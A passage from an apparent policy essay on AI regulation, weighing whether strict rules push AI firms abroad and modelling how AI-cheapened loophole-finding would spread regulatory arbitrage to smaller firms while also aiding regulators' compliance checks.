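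*Antitrust at a Crossroads*, from the technology trade association ACT, predicts that capital and talent will "migrate to more innovation-friendly jurisdictions" if the United States copies Europe's approach to digital markets. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes the related idea that a country must drop safety rules to stay ahead in AI. Abiri argues that leads don't last, since the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Abiri also cites a review of research on environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness.

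The environmental evidence may understate the risk of companies moving abroad, because factories are expensive to move, whereas an AI company can rent computers in another country. But AI companies also need specialised staff, who may not want to move. Strict rules can delay products and might influence where companies do their most heavily regulated work, but there is little sign that they have driven AI development abroad on a large scale. Common minimum standards would further reduce the incentive to move, and Heim and colleagues consider wide international adoption essential for cloud checkpoints.

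### If AI makes loopholes cheap to find

AI models can already read a long law and suggest ways around it for far less than a law firm would charge. In experiments with simulated rules, they have rediscovered loopholes that legislators had already closed and found new ones after each repair. Arbitrage favours large firms mainly because of the fixed cost *S*, which cheaper advice lowers.

If *S* fell from $3 million to $300,000 in the running example, the break-even point would fall from 1 million units to 100,000. The firm with 500,000 units would gain $1.2 million instead of losing $1.5 million. The firm with 10 million units would gain $29.7 million instead of $27 million, which would make little difference to its decision. Cheaper loopholes would therefore spread arbitrage to smaller firms more than they would enrich large ones.

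The fixed cost won't fall to zero, because a firm still has to find a partner, negotiate a contract and reorganise its work. Large firms would also keep some advantages. A high-volume firm would gain more from a partner too poor to pay its fines, and only a few companies could afford to train a large model and distil it.

Regulators can use the same tools. They have the advantage before a law takes effect, when they can search a draft for gaps and fix them before any company profits from them. Afterwards, the advantage probably shifts to companies, which need only one working loophole and can use it within days, while a legislature may need years to close it. Regulators would be better placed if they could update definitions quickly or rely on a broad anti-avoidance clause, though such a clause could overwhelm the courts if thousands of firms each had a plausible new argument.

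AI could help regulators more where the rule is clear but nobody checks compliance. A small agency could use it to compare thousands of company filings, trace where a dataset came from or choose which suppliers to inspect. Each of these would raise *p* for the obscure partners that inspectors now miss, and a firm can't avoid inspection by finding a cleverer reading of the law.
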